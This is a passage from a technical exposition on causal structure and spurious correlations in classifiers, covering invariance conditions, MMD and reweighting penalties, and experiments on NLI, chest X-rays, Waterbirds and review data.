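2. Does the label affect the spurious factor?
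3. Do the label and the spurious factor have a common cause?
4. Did the label and the spurious factor influence which examples entered the dataset?

Jin and colleagues' rule of thumb for question 1 is that whichever people produced first, the input or the label, is usually the cause, provided that they produced the other in response to it. The direction can differ between datasets for the same task. In the question-answering dataset SQuAD, annotators started from a piece of text and wrote a question that it answers, so predicting the answer from the question is anticausal. In Natural Questions, the search queries came first and the answers afterwards, so the same prediction is causal. Pooling the two datasets therefore mixes the two directions.

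*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) suggests a test for images. The image is a cause of the label if digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. A dermatologist who rates a photographed mole as benign, suspicious or malignant might rate an edited photograph differently, so predicting the rating is a causal-direction problem. Editing the photograph could not change the result of a biopsy, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal.

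If the problem is anticausal, the answers to questions 2 to 4 rarely change the condition, which remains f(X) ⊥ Z | Y even if the label affects Z. The analyst still has to rule out selection on the input itself and a common cause of Z and X⊥Z.

In the causal direction, the other three questions matter. The graphs so far had no arrow from Y to Z, but a doctor may make a diagnosis (Y) from a scan and then draw a mark (Z) on it, which becomes part of the saved image. The path X⊥Z → Y → Z is a chain, so an invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. If a common cause links Y and Z instead, the condition is f(X) ⊥ Z.

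Selection is easy to overlook. Castro and colleagues list quality control, hospital admission and benchmark curation among its sources. For example, doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied moles does not represent moles in general. Rebalancing the classes before training is also selection, based only on the label. In a confounded causal-direction problem, f(X) ⊥ Z then no longer follows, because rebalancing conditions on an effect of the collider Y.

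### Sentences written to order, pooled X-rays and toxicity ratings

In natural language inference (NLI), a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, as Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues describe in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). Workers for *Adversarial NLI* (2019) also received a target label and wrote a hypothesis to match. In all three datasets the label came before the hypothesis, so the problem is anticausal. It would be causal if annotators had instead read and judged existing sentence pairs.

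Annotators wrote the hypotheses to fit assigned labels, and the wording often reveals the label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and it predicted the right label for 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives about 35 percent. Words such as "nobody" and "never" strongly indicated contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" occurred only in contradictions, and suggests that annotators used it because it was convenient. If the premise describes a boy in a pool, the easiest contradiction to write is that nobody is in a pool. The label therefore affects the negation, and the condition is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

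Negation is an awkward choice of spurious factor, however, because changing it can change the correct label. Deleting "not" from the SNLI contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" would do this. A predictor with full counterfactual invariance to negation would therefore get some examples wrong, although a perfect predictor still satisfies the independence condition. Sentence length fits the definition better, because a writer can usually lengthen a sentence without changing what follows from it. Length also varies with the label in SNLI, where the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer.

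Cleaning such data can add selection. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, creating a new artifact. The condition given Y still holds after that deletion, which depends only on Y and Z. But it may not hold after deleting every example that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, because inclusion then depends on the whole hypothesis, including its invariant part.

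The causal structure of pooled X-rays is harder to establish. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in 1.2 percent from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent from Indiana. A neural network could identify the hospital system from the image alone, with over 99.9 percent accuracy for the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Let Z be the hospital system.

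Pneumonia changes the lungs and hence the image, which suggests an anticausal problem. But the labels came from radiologists' written reports, and a radiologist who saw an edited image might have written a different report. Castro and colleagues warn that such labels are ambiguous, because the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests or other results that reflect the disease directly. They conclude there may be no single correct answer and advise researchers to state their assumption.

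If the analyst decides that the image causes the label, the remaining questions are uncertain too. Illness may determine which hospital a patient goes to. Age may influence both illness and hospital, since patients averaged 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Selection is certain only in an experiment by Zech and colleagues, who drew 10,000 patients from each of these two systems so that pneumonia was, for example, 99 times as common in one sample as in the other.

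The labelling may also differ between hospitals. Software with handcrafted rules extracted the NIH labels from the reports, while Zech and colleagues labelled the Mount Sinai images with a text classifier trained on 405 hand-labelled reports. If one method detects pneumonia more readily than the other, the hospital affects the recorded label. This is the same kind of measurement error as in the reoffending example, and the analyst should not condition on that label.

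Rating the toxicity of online comments is a causal-direction problem, because raters score comments that someone has already written. (If the label were the author's own account of whether they meant to insult anyone, the problem would be anticausal.) Let Z be whether the comment mentions a particular demographic group. The rating comes later, so it cannot affect Z. Z and the rating probably have a common cause. For instance, a forum on religion may attract mentions of religious groups and also have stricter raters. That would give f(X) ⊥ Z, unless the forum also makes the rest of the comment more hostile, in which case the analyst needs to record the forum and condition on it. If raters score only the comments that users have reported, there is also selection.

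### Why no single condition suits every structure

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, organised these possibilities into one graph and proved that no fixed condition covers them all. They consider a model that trains on data from several environments, such as hospitals, and must then work in a new one. In their canonical graph, unobserved causal features Xc are the only causes of the label. Xc and a set of spurious factors, called attributes, together produce the input X. The environment E counts as a special attribute.

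Xc has the same role as X⊥Z, but the graph is narrower than the causal-direction graph of Veitch and colleagues because no attribute can affect the label through the text. It is also wider, because it allows several attributes at once and allows the label to affect an attribute.

Kaur and colleagues sort attributes into four types: independent, "causal", confounded and selected. A "causal" attribute is one that the label causes, whether or not the input causes the label. To avoid confusion, these attributes are called label-caused below.

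Their Proposition 3.1 lists the independences that Xc satisfies for each type, which a predictor should therefore satisfy too. In a second version of the graph, the environment E is also correlated with Xc, as when more women visit one hospital than another. Only the independences that are conditional on E still hold in that version.

| Type of attribute | What links Y and Z | Conditions if E is unrelated to Xc | Conditions that survive if E is correlated with Xc |
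|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | nothing | Xc ⊥ Z, with or without conditioning on Y, E or both; Xc ⊥ E | Xc ⊥ Z given E; Xc ⊥ Z given Y and E |
| Label-caused ("causal") | Y affects Z | Xc ⊥ Z given Y, or given Y and E; Xc ⊥ E | Xc ⊥ Z given Y and E |
| Confounded | a common cause | Xc ⊥ Z, or given E; Xc ⊥ E | Xc ⊥ Z given E |
| Selected | inclusion depends on Y and Z | Xc ⊥ Z given Y, or given Y and E | Xc ⊥ Z given Y and E |

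The entries for confounded and selected attributes match those derived earlier. If the attribute is independent, its only path to Xc passes through X, a collider, which blocks the path as long as X is not conditioned on. If the label causes the attribute, Y is the middle of a chain from Xc to Z, so conditioning on Y blocks that path. If E is correlated with Xc, another path runs from Xc through E to Z, and only conditioning on E blocks it. An analyst who is unsure about that correlation should therefore condition on E as well.

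By Theorem 3.1, no single independence condition on Xc, the attributes and Y is valid for every structure in this family, even with only one attribute. One can check the candidates against the table. Xc ⊥ Z fails for label-caused and selected attributes, and Xc ⊥ Z | Y fails for confounded ones. Also conditioning on E fixes neither. Independence from the environment, Xc ⊥ E, fails under selection, and it fails for every structure when E is correlated with Xc.

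The theorem also states that an algorithm with one fixed condition must fail on some dataset. Failure means that the predictor's average loss changes when the association between Z and Y changes, even though P(Y | Xc) stays the same. The proof relies on Theorem 2.1. Suppose a predictor violates a condition that Xc satisfies. Any function of Xc alone would inherit the condition, so the predictor must also depend on Z. Changing how often Z accompanies each label will then generally change the predictor's average loss, although the loss could stay constant by coincidence while the predictions shift.

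The theorem also needs a restriction to useful predictors, because a model that gives every input the same score satisfies both f(X) ⊥ Z and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, and its loss does not depend on Z.

In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues reverse the arrow between Xc and Y. Label-caused, confounded and selected attributes then all require conditioning on Y. The NLI example therefore doesn't require deciding whether the label really comes from the reader's judgement or the worker's instruction, because negation is label-caused and requires conditioning on Y in both directions.

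They also classify attributes in well-known datasets. They treat the hospital as independent of the label in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours, because hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan the slides. In the X-rays of Zech and colleagues, the hospital is strongly correlated with the label, so the same attribute can be of different types in different datasets. Some of their classifications are debatable. They call a patient's position during a scan confounded with disease, because patients lying down were more likely to be ill. But if patients lie down because illness has made them too weak to stand, position is label-caused, and the condition changes in the causal direction.

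### What tests on the data can reveal

An ordinary statistical test can show whether Z is independent of Y. To separate the other three types, Kaur and colleagues propose two further tests, which require data from several environments:

- If Y ⊥ E | Z, the attribute is selected.
- If that fails but X ⊥ E | Z, Y, the attribute is label-caused.
- If both fail, the attribute is confounded.

Under selection, the environment is linked to the label only through Z, along E → Z → S ← Y, so conditioning on Z blocks this path. For the other types, Z is a collider, so conditioning on it connects E to Y, either directly (Y → Z ← E) or through the confounder (Y ← U → Z ← E), and the first test fails. The second test also conditions on Y. If Y causes Z, this blocks the path between Xc and E. If Y and Z are confounded, Y is also a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path Xc → Y ← U → Z ← E, so the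 input still varies with the environment.

These tests assume that the analyst has recorded every attribute, that all attributes correlated with the label are of the same type, and that the environments do not differ in Xc. They also need faithfulness and enough samples to test whether data as complex as images or text are independent of E.

Another assumption is that all environments share one selection rule. Kaur and colleagues' synthetic dataset for selection violates it because the rule changes between environments. Ignoring label noise, Y then depends on E even given Z, so the first test would fail and the second would classify the attribute as label-caused. This mistake is harmless here because both types call for conditioning on Y, but the classification depends heavily on the assumed graph.

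When environments also differ in Xc, the tests stop working. Xc affects Y, so Y varies with E whatever Z is. Xc also affects X directly, so X varies with E even after conditioning on Z and Y. Both tests therefore fail for all three types, and an analyst who relied on them would call every attribute confounded. Kaur and colleagues state that observed data cannot distinguish the types in this case, so someone has to specify them. Environments often differ in this way, since hospitals usually serve different populations.

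### Experiments with matched and mismatched conditions

Kaur and colleagues built an algorithm called Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user specifies each attribute's type, and the algorithm looks up the corresponding condition and penalises departures from it during training. They tested it mainly on images whose spurious factors they controlled.

Small NORB contains photographs of toys in five categories. In training, the lighting matched the category 90 percent of the time in one environment and 95 percent in the other, while in the test environment the two were unrelated. The lighting depended on the category, so it was label-caused. The environments also contained different toys, so E was correlated with Xc, and the right condition was independence given both Y and E. The researchers trained models under four candidate conditions:

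| Condition enforced on small NORB | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| f(X) ⊥ Z | 72.7% |
| f(X) ⊥ Z given E | 76.2% |
| f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | 79.7% |
| f(X) ⊥ Z given Y and E | 85.4% |

All four did better than ordinary training, which reached 65.5 percent, so even a mismatched penalty was better than none at this setting. But accuracy fell below 40 percent when the penalty that conditioned on E alone was given more weight, while it hardly changed when the penalty with the right condition was given more weight.

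In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour agreed with the label 90 and 80 percent of the time in the two training environments but 10 percent of the time in the test environment. The environments drew their digits from the same distribution, so conditioning on the environment E as well as the label Y should have made little difference. Accuracy was 69.7 percent when conditioning on Y alone and 70.4 percent when conditioning on both. Random errors in a quarter of the labels limit any predictor that ignores colour to 75 percent accuracy.

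The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that match the kind of bird 95 percent of the time. The Waterbirds figures below are for the combination of bird and background on which the model performs worst. In the rows with two factors, the second factor is an independent attribute.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best of 14 other methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
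| Colored MNIST | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Colored MNIST, with rotation | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Small NORB, lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Small NORB, lighting and camera angle | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Waterbirds, with weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

The researchers also ran CACM on small NORB with the two attributes swapped, specifying the camera angle as label-caused and the lighting as independent. Accuracy fell from 69.6 to 65.1 percent, close to the accuracy of ordinary training. Each figure has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the drop is suggestive but not conclusive.

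Part of CACM's lead comes from extra information. On Colored MNIST and small NORB, it received the colour or lighting of every training image, while most of its competitors received only the images and the environment. For a fairer comparison on a synthetic dataset, Kaur and colleagues gave the other methods environments defined by the spurious factor. The best of them reached 75.0 percent, against 89.3 percent for CACM. On the single-factor Waterbirds task, all methods had the same information, and CACM still led by 6 points. The comparison of four conditions on small NORB also avoids this problem because all four used the same method.

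For every method, the researchers used validation data that followed the test distribution to choose settings such as the penalty weight. A developer facing an unknown environment would not have such data. Tuning this way probably inflates accuracy most in the mismatched conditions, because accuracy there depends heavily on the weight.

The image experiments covered only label-caused and independent attributes. The evidence that conditioning on Y hurts under confounding comes from a synthetic dataset with two input features. On that dataset, the unconditional penalty gave better results for the confounded attribute, and the penalty conditioned on Y gave better results for the label-caused and selected attributes, as the theorem predicts.

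### When only the environment is known

Often nobody has recorded the spurious factors, or even knows what they are. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) studies what an analyst can do with environment labels alone. One of its examples is a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. The model's performance varied between clinics, possibly because of lighting, worn cameras or inconsistent use of eye drops.

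They assume that causal relations are the same in every environment and that only the distribution of an unobserved confounder differs. The confounder affects both the label and the spurious factors, so the association between them varies across environments. Under these assumptions, they prove that only three families of graphs are possible, and each requires a different kind of invariance. Many published methods already enforce one of these kinds of invariance.

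| Structure | Example | Condition | What a matching method does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | eye disease from retinal photographs, across clinics | f(X) ⊥ E given Y | matches the distribution of representations within each label |
| Confounded outcome | helpfulness of reviews, across product types | f(X) ⊥ E | matches the overall distribution of representations |
| Confounded descendant | disease from medical tests, across hospitals | Y ⊥ E given f(X) | looks for a representation with a stable relation to the label |

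In the confounded-descendant case, the input contains both causes and effects of the label, and the invariant part consists of the causes. As with calibration, the condition Y ⊥ E | f(X) requires f(X) to keep all the information in X⊥Z about the label. Here f(X) can be any quantity the model computes from the input, including an intermediate representation rather than the final prediction.

The review example shows how demanding the assumptions are. f(X) ⊥ E holds only if the invariant part of the text has the same distribution for every product type, but reviews of books and electronics discuss different things. This correlation between E and Xc also makes Kaur and colleagues' tests fail.

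Wang and Veitch offer their result as an explanation for why, of the many methods designed to achieve invariance across environments, none consistently outperforms ordinary training on realistic benchmarks. They observe that most benchmark tasks are anticausal, and that methods matching distributions within each label have tended to do better on them than methods matching overall distributions.

A test of invariant risk minimization (IRM) demonstrated the importance of structure. IRM looks for a representation on which a single predictor is optimal in every environment. The test problem has a binary label and two binary features. The stable feature agrees with the label 75 percent of the time. The spurious feature agrees with it 80 to 95 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent in the test environment. The share of each label also varies between training environments.

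In the anticausal version, where the label came first, IRM kept using the spurious feature. A variant that first reweighted the examples to give every environment the same mix of labels learned not to use it. In the other version, where the stable feature came first and caused the label, plain IRM succeeded, but the reweighted variant returned a score of zero for every input because the reweighting had destroyed the stable relation between the feature and the label. Reweighting by label is routine and often undocumented, so practitioners may be assuming a causal structure without noticing.

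If both labels are equally common in every environment, the two versions generate the same data, so no test could show whether the label caused the stable feature or the feature caused the label, however large the sample. The choice between the two variants of IRM does no harm in this case, since both lead to the same predictor.

### Whether newer methods can learn the structure

Researchers in causal discovery try to infer graphs from data, and two papers bear on how much an analyst still has to know in advance. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) uses the principle that P(effect | cause) should stay the same when the distribution of the cause changes. Its method creates such changes by discarding part of a single dataset. According to a footnote, the true graph cannot be found without interventions, because different graphs can imply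 the same statistical constraints.

Natural differences between environments can sometimes replace interventions. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that a base environment plus two sufficiently different ones are enough to identify the whole graph, even when the mechanisms are nonlinear. Earlier results for such general models needed more environments as the number of variables grew.

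Their argument uses the slope of the data's log-probability with respect to each variable, compared across environments. Because the mechanisms are the same in every environment, taking differences in slope between environments, and then the ratio of two such differences, cancels the mechanisms' contribution. For a variable that causes no others, this ratio depends only on the variable's own random noise and is therefore independent of all the other variables. The algorithm finds such a variable, removes it and repeats until all the variables are in causal order. On synthetic data with three environments, it got roughly 10 percent of the arrows wrong in graphs of 3 variables and roughly 30 percent in graphs of 20, while established methods that use a single environment did no better than a random ordering.

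The proof assumes that there are no unobserved common causes and no selection, so it presupposes the answers to questions 3 and 4. It also assumes that the analyst has measured the causal variables directly, but in a review or an X-ray the invariant part has to be inferred from the words or pixels. Even question 1 mostly can't be answered this way, because the theory covers continuous variables and labels such as "pneumonia" or "contradiction" are categorical.

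## Adding the penalty to training, and what a mismatched one does

Once an analyst knows which independence condition an invariant predictor would satisfy, they can train a model towards it. Veitch and colleagues do this by adding one term to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction loss + λ × penalty

The prediction loss is a standard one, such as cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The penalty measures how far the predictions are from satisfying the condition, and λ sets its weight. Training requires the value of Z for every example, but the finished model needs only the input X.

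When the label and the spurious factor are both binary, the two penalties are:

- marginal penalty = MMD(f(X) given Z = 0, f(X) given Z = 1)
- conditional penalty = MMD(f(X) given Y = 0 and Z = 0, f(X) given Y = 0 and Z = 1) + MMD(f(X) given Y = 1 and Z = 0, f(X) given Y = 1 and Z = 1)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two probability distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The marginal penalty is therefore zero exactly when f(X) ⊥ Z, and the conditional penalty is zero exactly when f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Other measures of dependence would also work. For example, a second network, called an adversary, can be trained to recover Z from the first network's predictions while the first network is trained to prevent this.

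### Estimating the penalty during training

MMD relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two predictions are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²). It equals 1 for identical predictions and approaches 0 when they differ by several times σ, the bandwidth. Neural networks learn from one small batch of examples at a time, called a minibatch, and the estimate for each minibatch is

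MMD² = (average k over pairs with Z = 0) + (average k over pairs with Z = 1) − 2 × (average k over mixed pairs).

Suppose a minibatch has two examples with Z = 0 and two with Z = 1, and σ = 1. If both scores are 0 in one group and 2 in the other, the average kernel value is 1 within each group and 0.135 between groups, so MMD² is 1.73. If each group instead has one score of 0 and one of 2, all three averages are 0.57 and MMD² is zero.

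With σ = 10, the first of these minibatches would give an MMD² of only 0.04. When σ is much larger than the differences between scores, MMD² is roughly the squared difference between the two group averages, divided by σ². With a kernel this wide, a predictor can therefore have a penalty near zero when the group averages match, even if the two distributions still differ in spread or shape.

The same approximation helps explain why published values of λ differ so much. Veitch and colleagues applied the penalty to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, with a bandwidth of 10 and values of λ up to 128. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, tried bandwidths from 10 to 1,000 and values of λ from 1,000 to 10 million. Making the kernel ten times as wide divides MMD² by about 100, so λ must be about 100 times as large to have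 the same effect.

### When some groups are small

The conditional penalty splits each minibatch by label as well as by Z, which can leave very few examples in some groups. In one experiment, Makar and colleagues sampled chest X-rays so that 30 percent of patients had pneumonia, including 90 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men. Women without pneumonia then make up 2.5 percent of the data, and about two-thirds of random minibatches of 16 examples contain none.

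A group that is small but not empty distorts the estimate. The formula above counts each example's similarity to itself, which is always 1. If both groups have n examples from the same distribution, MMD² averages 2(1 − κ)/n instead of zero, where κ is the average similarity of two independent predictions. Training can reduce this excess only by making all the predictions more alike. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes the bias, but the estimate remains noisy.

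Larger minibatches are the simplest remedy. Veitch and colleagues used 1,024 examples per minibatch, which gave them about 150 in each of the smallest groups of their balanced binary datasets. Makar and colleagues tested different minibatch sizes on a bird-classification task. With 16 examples per minibatch, the conditional penalty produced far less accurate models than their own method did, and its results varied more between runs at every size.

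The analyst can also draw equal numbers of examples from each combination of Y and Z. The conditional penalty still measures the same thing, because it only compares groups with the same label, regardless of how common each group is. But this sampling changes the marginal penalty and the prediction loss, so the analyst has to weight those terms to restore the original proportions.

No sampling scheme helps if a combination never occurs in the data. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger point out in *DISCO* (2026) that if every waterbird in a dataset appears over water, nothing in the data separates the bird from its background. Someone would have to collect or construct at least a few exceptions.

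If Z has more than two values, Makar and colleagues suggest one MMD term for each pair of values. With eight hospitals there are 28 pairs, and a conditional penalty needs 28 terms for each label, so the shortage of examples soon becomes severe.

### Choosing λ

Held-out data from the training source is a poor guide for choosing λ. It contains the same association between Y and Z, so a model that exploits the association scores well, and a λ near zero often scores best. Validation data from the target setting would solve the problem, but developers rarely have any.

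Makar and colleagues propose choosing in two steps:

1. For each candidate λ and bandwidth, compute the penalty on each of several held-out folds of the data. Discard the candidate if the average differs significantly from zero.
2. Among the candidates that remain, choose the one that predicts best.

The held-out penalty matters because a model can overfit the penalty as well as the labels, so its predictions may look independent of Z on the training examples but still depend on it elsewhere. When data are scarce, however, the significance test in step 1 can miss even a large dependence, because a noisy estimate may not differ significantly from zero. It therefore helps to plot held-out accuracy against the held-out penalty for a wide range of λ, spaced by constant multiples, and check that the chosen model lies where the penalty has levelled off and accuracy has not yet collapsed.

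Neither the test nor the plot can show whether the analyst chose the right penalty, because a model can drive the wrong one to zero too. We need experiments to see what happens when it does.

### Experiments with matched and mismatched penalties

In 2021, Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, a language model then a standard starting point for text classifiers. They fine-tuned it many times on each dataset, varying only the type of penalty and λ.

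The first dataset had a spurious factor, Z, that they could edit perfectly. They took 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, kept the first 20 words or word pieces of each, and trained the model to predict Y, whether the reviewer gave four or five stars. They set Z by a coin flip for each review. If Z = 1, they added "xxxxx" to some very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx", and if Z = 0, they added "yyyyy". (The paper's main text lists the marked words as "the" and "a", while its appendix lists "and" and "the".) They then resampled the reviews so that Y and Z agreed only 30 percent of the time, which left 13,315 for training. Swapping the suffixes in a review gives an exact spurious-factor pair.

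Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so this problem is anticausal and the conditional penalty is the matching one. With that penalty, as few as 1.4 percent of predictions flipped when the suffixes were swapped, and accuracy fell only a little. With the marginal penalty, at least 2.8 percent flipped, and the models it made insensitive to the suffixes had very low accuracy.

The next two datasets came from the product-category and helpfulness problems, where the spurious factor is real sentiment. For the anticausal dataset, the researchers selected reviews so that positive sentiment and the "Clothing" tag again agreed 30 percent of the time, which left 157,616 reviews for training. For the causal dataset, which had 58,393 training reviews, the label was whether a review's "helpful" votes exceeded a threshold, and the researchers set different thresholds for positive and negative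 reviews to produce the same 30 percent agreement.

That threshold makes the causal version a case of label error that depends on Z, not of an unobserved common cause, but the marginal penalty is the matching one in both cases. The match is only approximate because the researchers also dropped some reviews with no votes. This is selection on an effect of the text, and it can make the invariant part of the text depend on sentiment if sentiment and votes are related in the original data.

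As a stress test, they replaced positive adjectives in each review with random negative ones, and vice versa. In both versions, training with the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the anticausal version, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than ordinary training did. This can happen because a model can lower the marginal penalty by adding a direct dependence on sentiment, as the score C − 0.48Z does.

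The researchers also tested the models on reviews with other levels of agreement between sentiment and label. As agreement rose from 30 percent, ordinary models became much less accurate, and in the causal version they did worse than chance at 80 percent agreement. Models with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like their training data, because they could no longer use the association, but their accuracy fell much less on other data.

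The last dataset, MultiNLI, was also an anticausal problem, and Z indicated whether the second sentence contained one of a few negation words. The researchers measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and negation and reported the lowest. The conditional penalty raised this figure considerably and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

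### Why a mismatched penalty fails, and how to recognise it

When Y is binary and correlated with Z, a predictor that satisfies both independence conditions cannot distinguish the labels. In an anticausal problem, driving the marginal penalty to zero therefore makes the predictor either useless or not invariant. The suffix experiment produced a nearly useless predictor, and the product-category experiment produced one that was not invariant. The same argument applies to the conditional penalty in a causal-direction problem with confounding.

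A mismatched penalty tends to show itself in one of these ways:

- The penalty falls as λ increases, but edits to Z change the predictions as much as before, or more.
- Edits stop changing the predictions only at values of λ that also destroy accuracy.
- Accuracy does not improve on the examples where Z points to the wrong label, such as contradictions without negation.
- Performance on shifted data drops sharply when λ increases a little, as it did for one of the mismatched conditions that Kaur and colleagues tried on small NORB.

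Even the matching penalty modestly lowers accuracy on data like the training data when it stops the model from using the association between Y and Z, so a modest fall is not a sign of a mismatched penalty. In an anticausal problem, one can tell whether the penalty is mismatched by measuring accuracy on held-out data weighted so that Y and Z are unrelated. The association does not help prediction there, so accuracy should not fall if the model gave up only the association.

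Even with the right penalty, too large a λ can push the model towards a constant prediction. On MultiNLI, the most heavily penalised models gave every input the same label, and their worst-group accuracy was zero because they never predicted the other two labels. Overall accuracy then equals the share of the predicted label, which can be fairly high if that label is common. In a milder form that is easy to miss, the probabilities all move towards the average, which lowers the penalty, but the ranking of examples depends on Z as much as before.

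### Reweighting the data first

In an anticausal problem, there is a way to avoid splitting each minibatch by label. The invariant part of the input is correlated with Z only because Y is, so if the data had no association between Y and Z, the invariant part would be independent of Z without any conditioning. Makar and colleagues create this situation by giving each example the weight

u(y, z) = P(Y = y) P(Z = z) / P(Y = y, Z = z).

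The weight is large for combinations of Y and Z that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated. In the X-ray data, each woman without pneumonia gets a weight of 7, each man with pneumonia 3, each man without it 0.78 and each woman with it 0.33. The method applies these weights to the prediction loss and to a marginal MMD penalty, which now compares only two groups.

With unlimited data, reweighting alone would be enough under their assumptions, which are that the label affects the input only through features that Z does not affect, and that those features can be fully recovered from the input. Using Z then does not improve a model's predictions on data without the association. But real datasets are finite, and a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the result. The penalty counteracts this by ruling out many of the models that fit those examples by chance.

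Makar and colleagues analyze the penalty's effect on a linear model with weights w. Let Δ be the difference between the average inputs for the two values of Z in the reweighted data. If the penalty keeps MMD below τ, the component of w in the direction of Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. The more Z changes the average input, the more tightly the penalty limits the model's use of that change. In reweighted data this limit excludes no invariant predictor, so it does not reduce accuracy. Without reweighting, a strict marginal penalty would exclude the best invariant predictor.

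The X-ray experiment compared the possible combinations on images from CheXpert, a public collection. Each figure below is the probability that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Training method | Test data with the training association | Test data where sex and pneumonia are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
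| Reweighting alone | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Conditional penalty, no reweighting | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Marginal penalty, no reweighting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The conditional and unweighted marginal penalties both gave stable but mediocre results, for different reasons. The conditional penalty is correct but hard to estimate, while the unweighted marginal penalty enforces the wrong condition. The last row is suspect because ordinary training should do well on test data with the same association as its training data, yet it scored far below reweighting alone, with a standard error of 0.06 over five runs. The model probably trained badly, so the advantage over it is weak evidence.

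The right weights, like the right penalty, depend on the causal structure. Makar and colleagues state that their results extend beyond anticausal problems if the association is purely spurious. In the causal direction, this is true when the association comes from selection, but not when it comes from confounding. In the earlier causal-direction example with confounding, C and Z start out independent, but after reweighting, C is positive in 40 percent of cases with Z = +1 and 60 percent of cases with Z = −1. The marginal penalty then penalizes a dependence that the reweighting created, so an analyst with confounded causal-direction data should use that penalty without the weights.

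### Spurious factors with too many values to group

Sometimes an analyst can identify the part of the input that carries a spurious factor but cannot reduce that part to a few categories. For example, the border of an X-ray shows traces of the scanner and the hospital's procedures, but almost no two borders are identical, so there are no groups to compare.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for such cases called Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD). The first stage makes Y and Z independent, either by reweighting or by training a generative model to produce inputs for random combinations of Y and Z. The weights are the same as those of Makar and colleagues, written as P(y) / P(y | z), and a separate model estimates P(y | z) from the border. The second stage learns a representation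 r(X) that predicts the label while carrying as little information as possible about Z. Another network estimates that information by learning to distinguish real combinations of Y, r(X) and Z from combinations with Z shuffled.

The second stage is necessary when features mix the label and the spurious factor, which Makar and colleagues assume does not happen. Suppose the input contains two measurements, Y − Z + noise and Y + Z + noise. Even if Y and Z are independent in the training data, a model will rely more on the less noisy measurement, so its predictions will vary with Z. Adding the two measurements cancels Z, and the penalty pushes the model toward combinations like this.

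NuRD's penalty requires the pair (Y, r(X)) to be independent of Z in the reweighted data. Because Y is already independent of Z there, this is equivalent to r(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the same condition as before. NuRD adds a way to enforce this condition without sorting examples by the value of Z.

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD on data where the association between Y and Z was reversed at test time. They chose all settings using held-out training data, without using any data from the test distribution.

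| Task | What served as Z | Ordinary training | NuRD with reweighting | NuRD with a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | the brightest pixel | 10% | 75% | 68% |
| Waterbirds | the border of the image | 66% | 83% | no better than chance |
| Pneumonia, from two pooled X-ray collections | the border of the image | 37% | 61% | 41% |

On the digits, a model that ignores colour can again reach at most 75 percent. On the birds, a model trained on data without the association reached 90 percent. The X-ray result is a large improvement but only 11 points better than guessing. This may be because scanners leave traces across the whole image and the border captures only some of them. The generative version depends on realistic synthetic images, which are hard to produce from a few thousand examples, so reweighting is the safer choice.

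### Continuous labels and factors

Grouping also fails when the label is continuous. If a model estimates a person's age or the angle of a face, almost no two examples in a minibatch share a label, so there are too few examples per label to compute the conditional penalty.

*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2024) uses a kernel measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt Conditional Independence Criterion (HSCIC). At each value of the conditioning variables, HSCIC estimates the joint distribution of the prediction and Z and compares it with what independence would imply. It uses regression to combine information from examples with similar values, so it doesn't need exact matches, and the variables can be any mixture of continuous and categorical.

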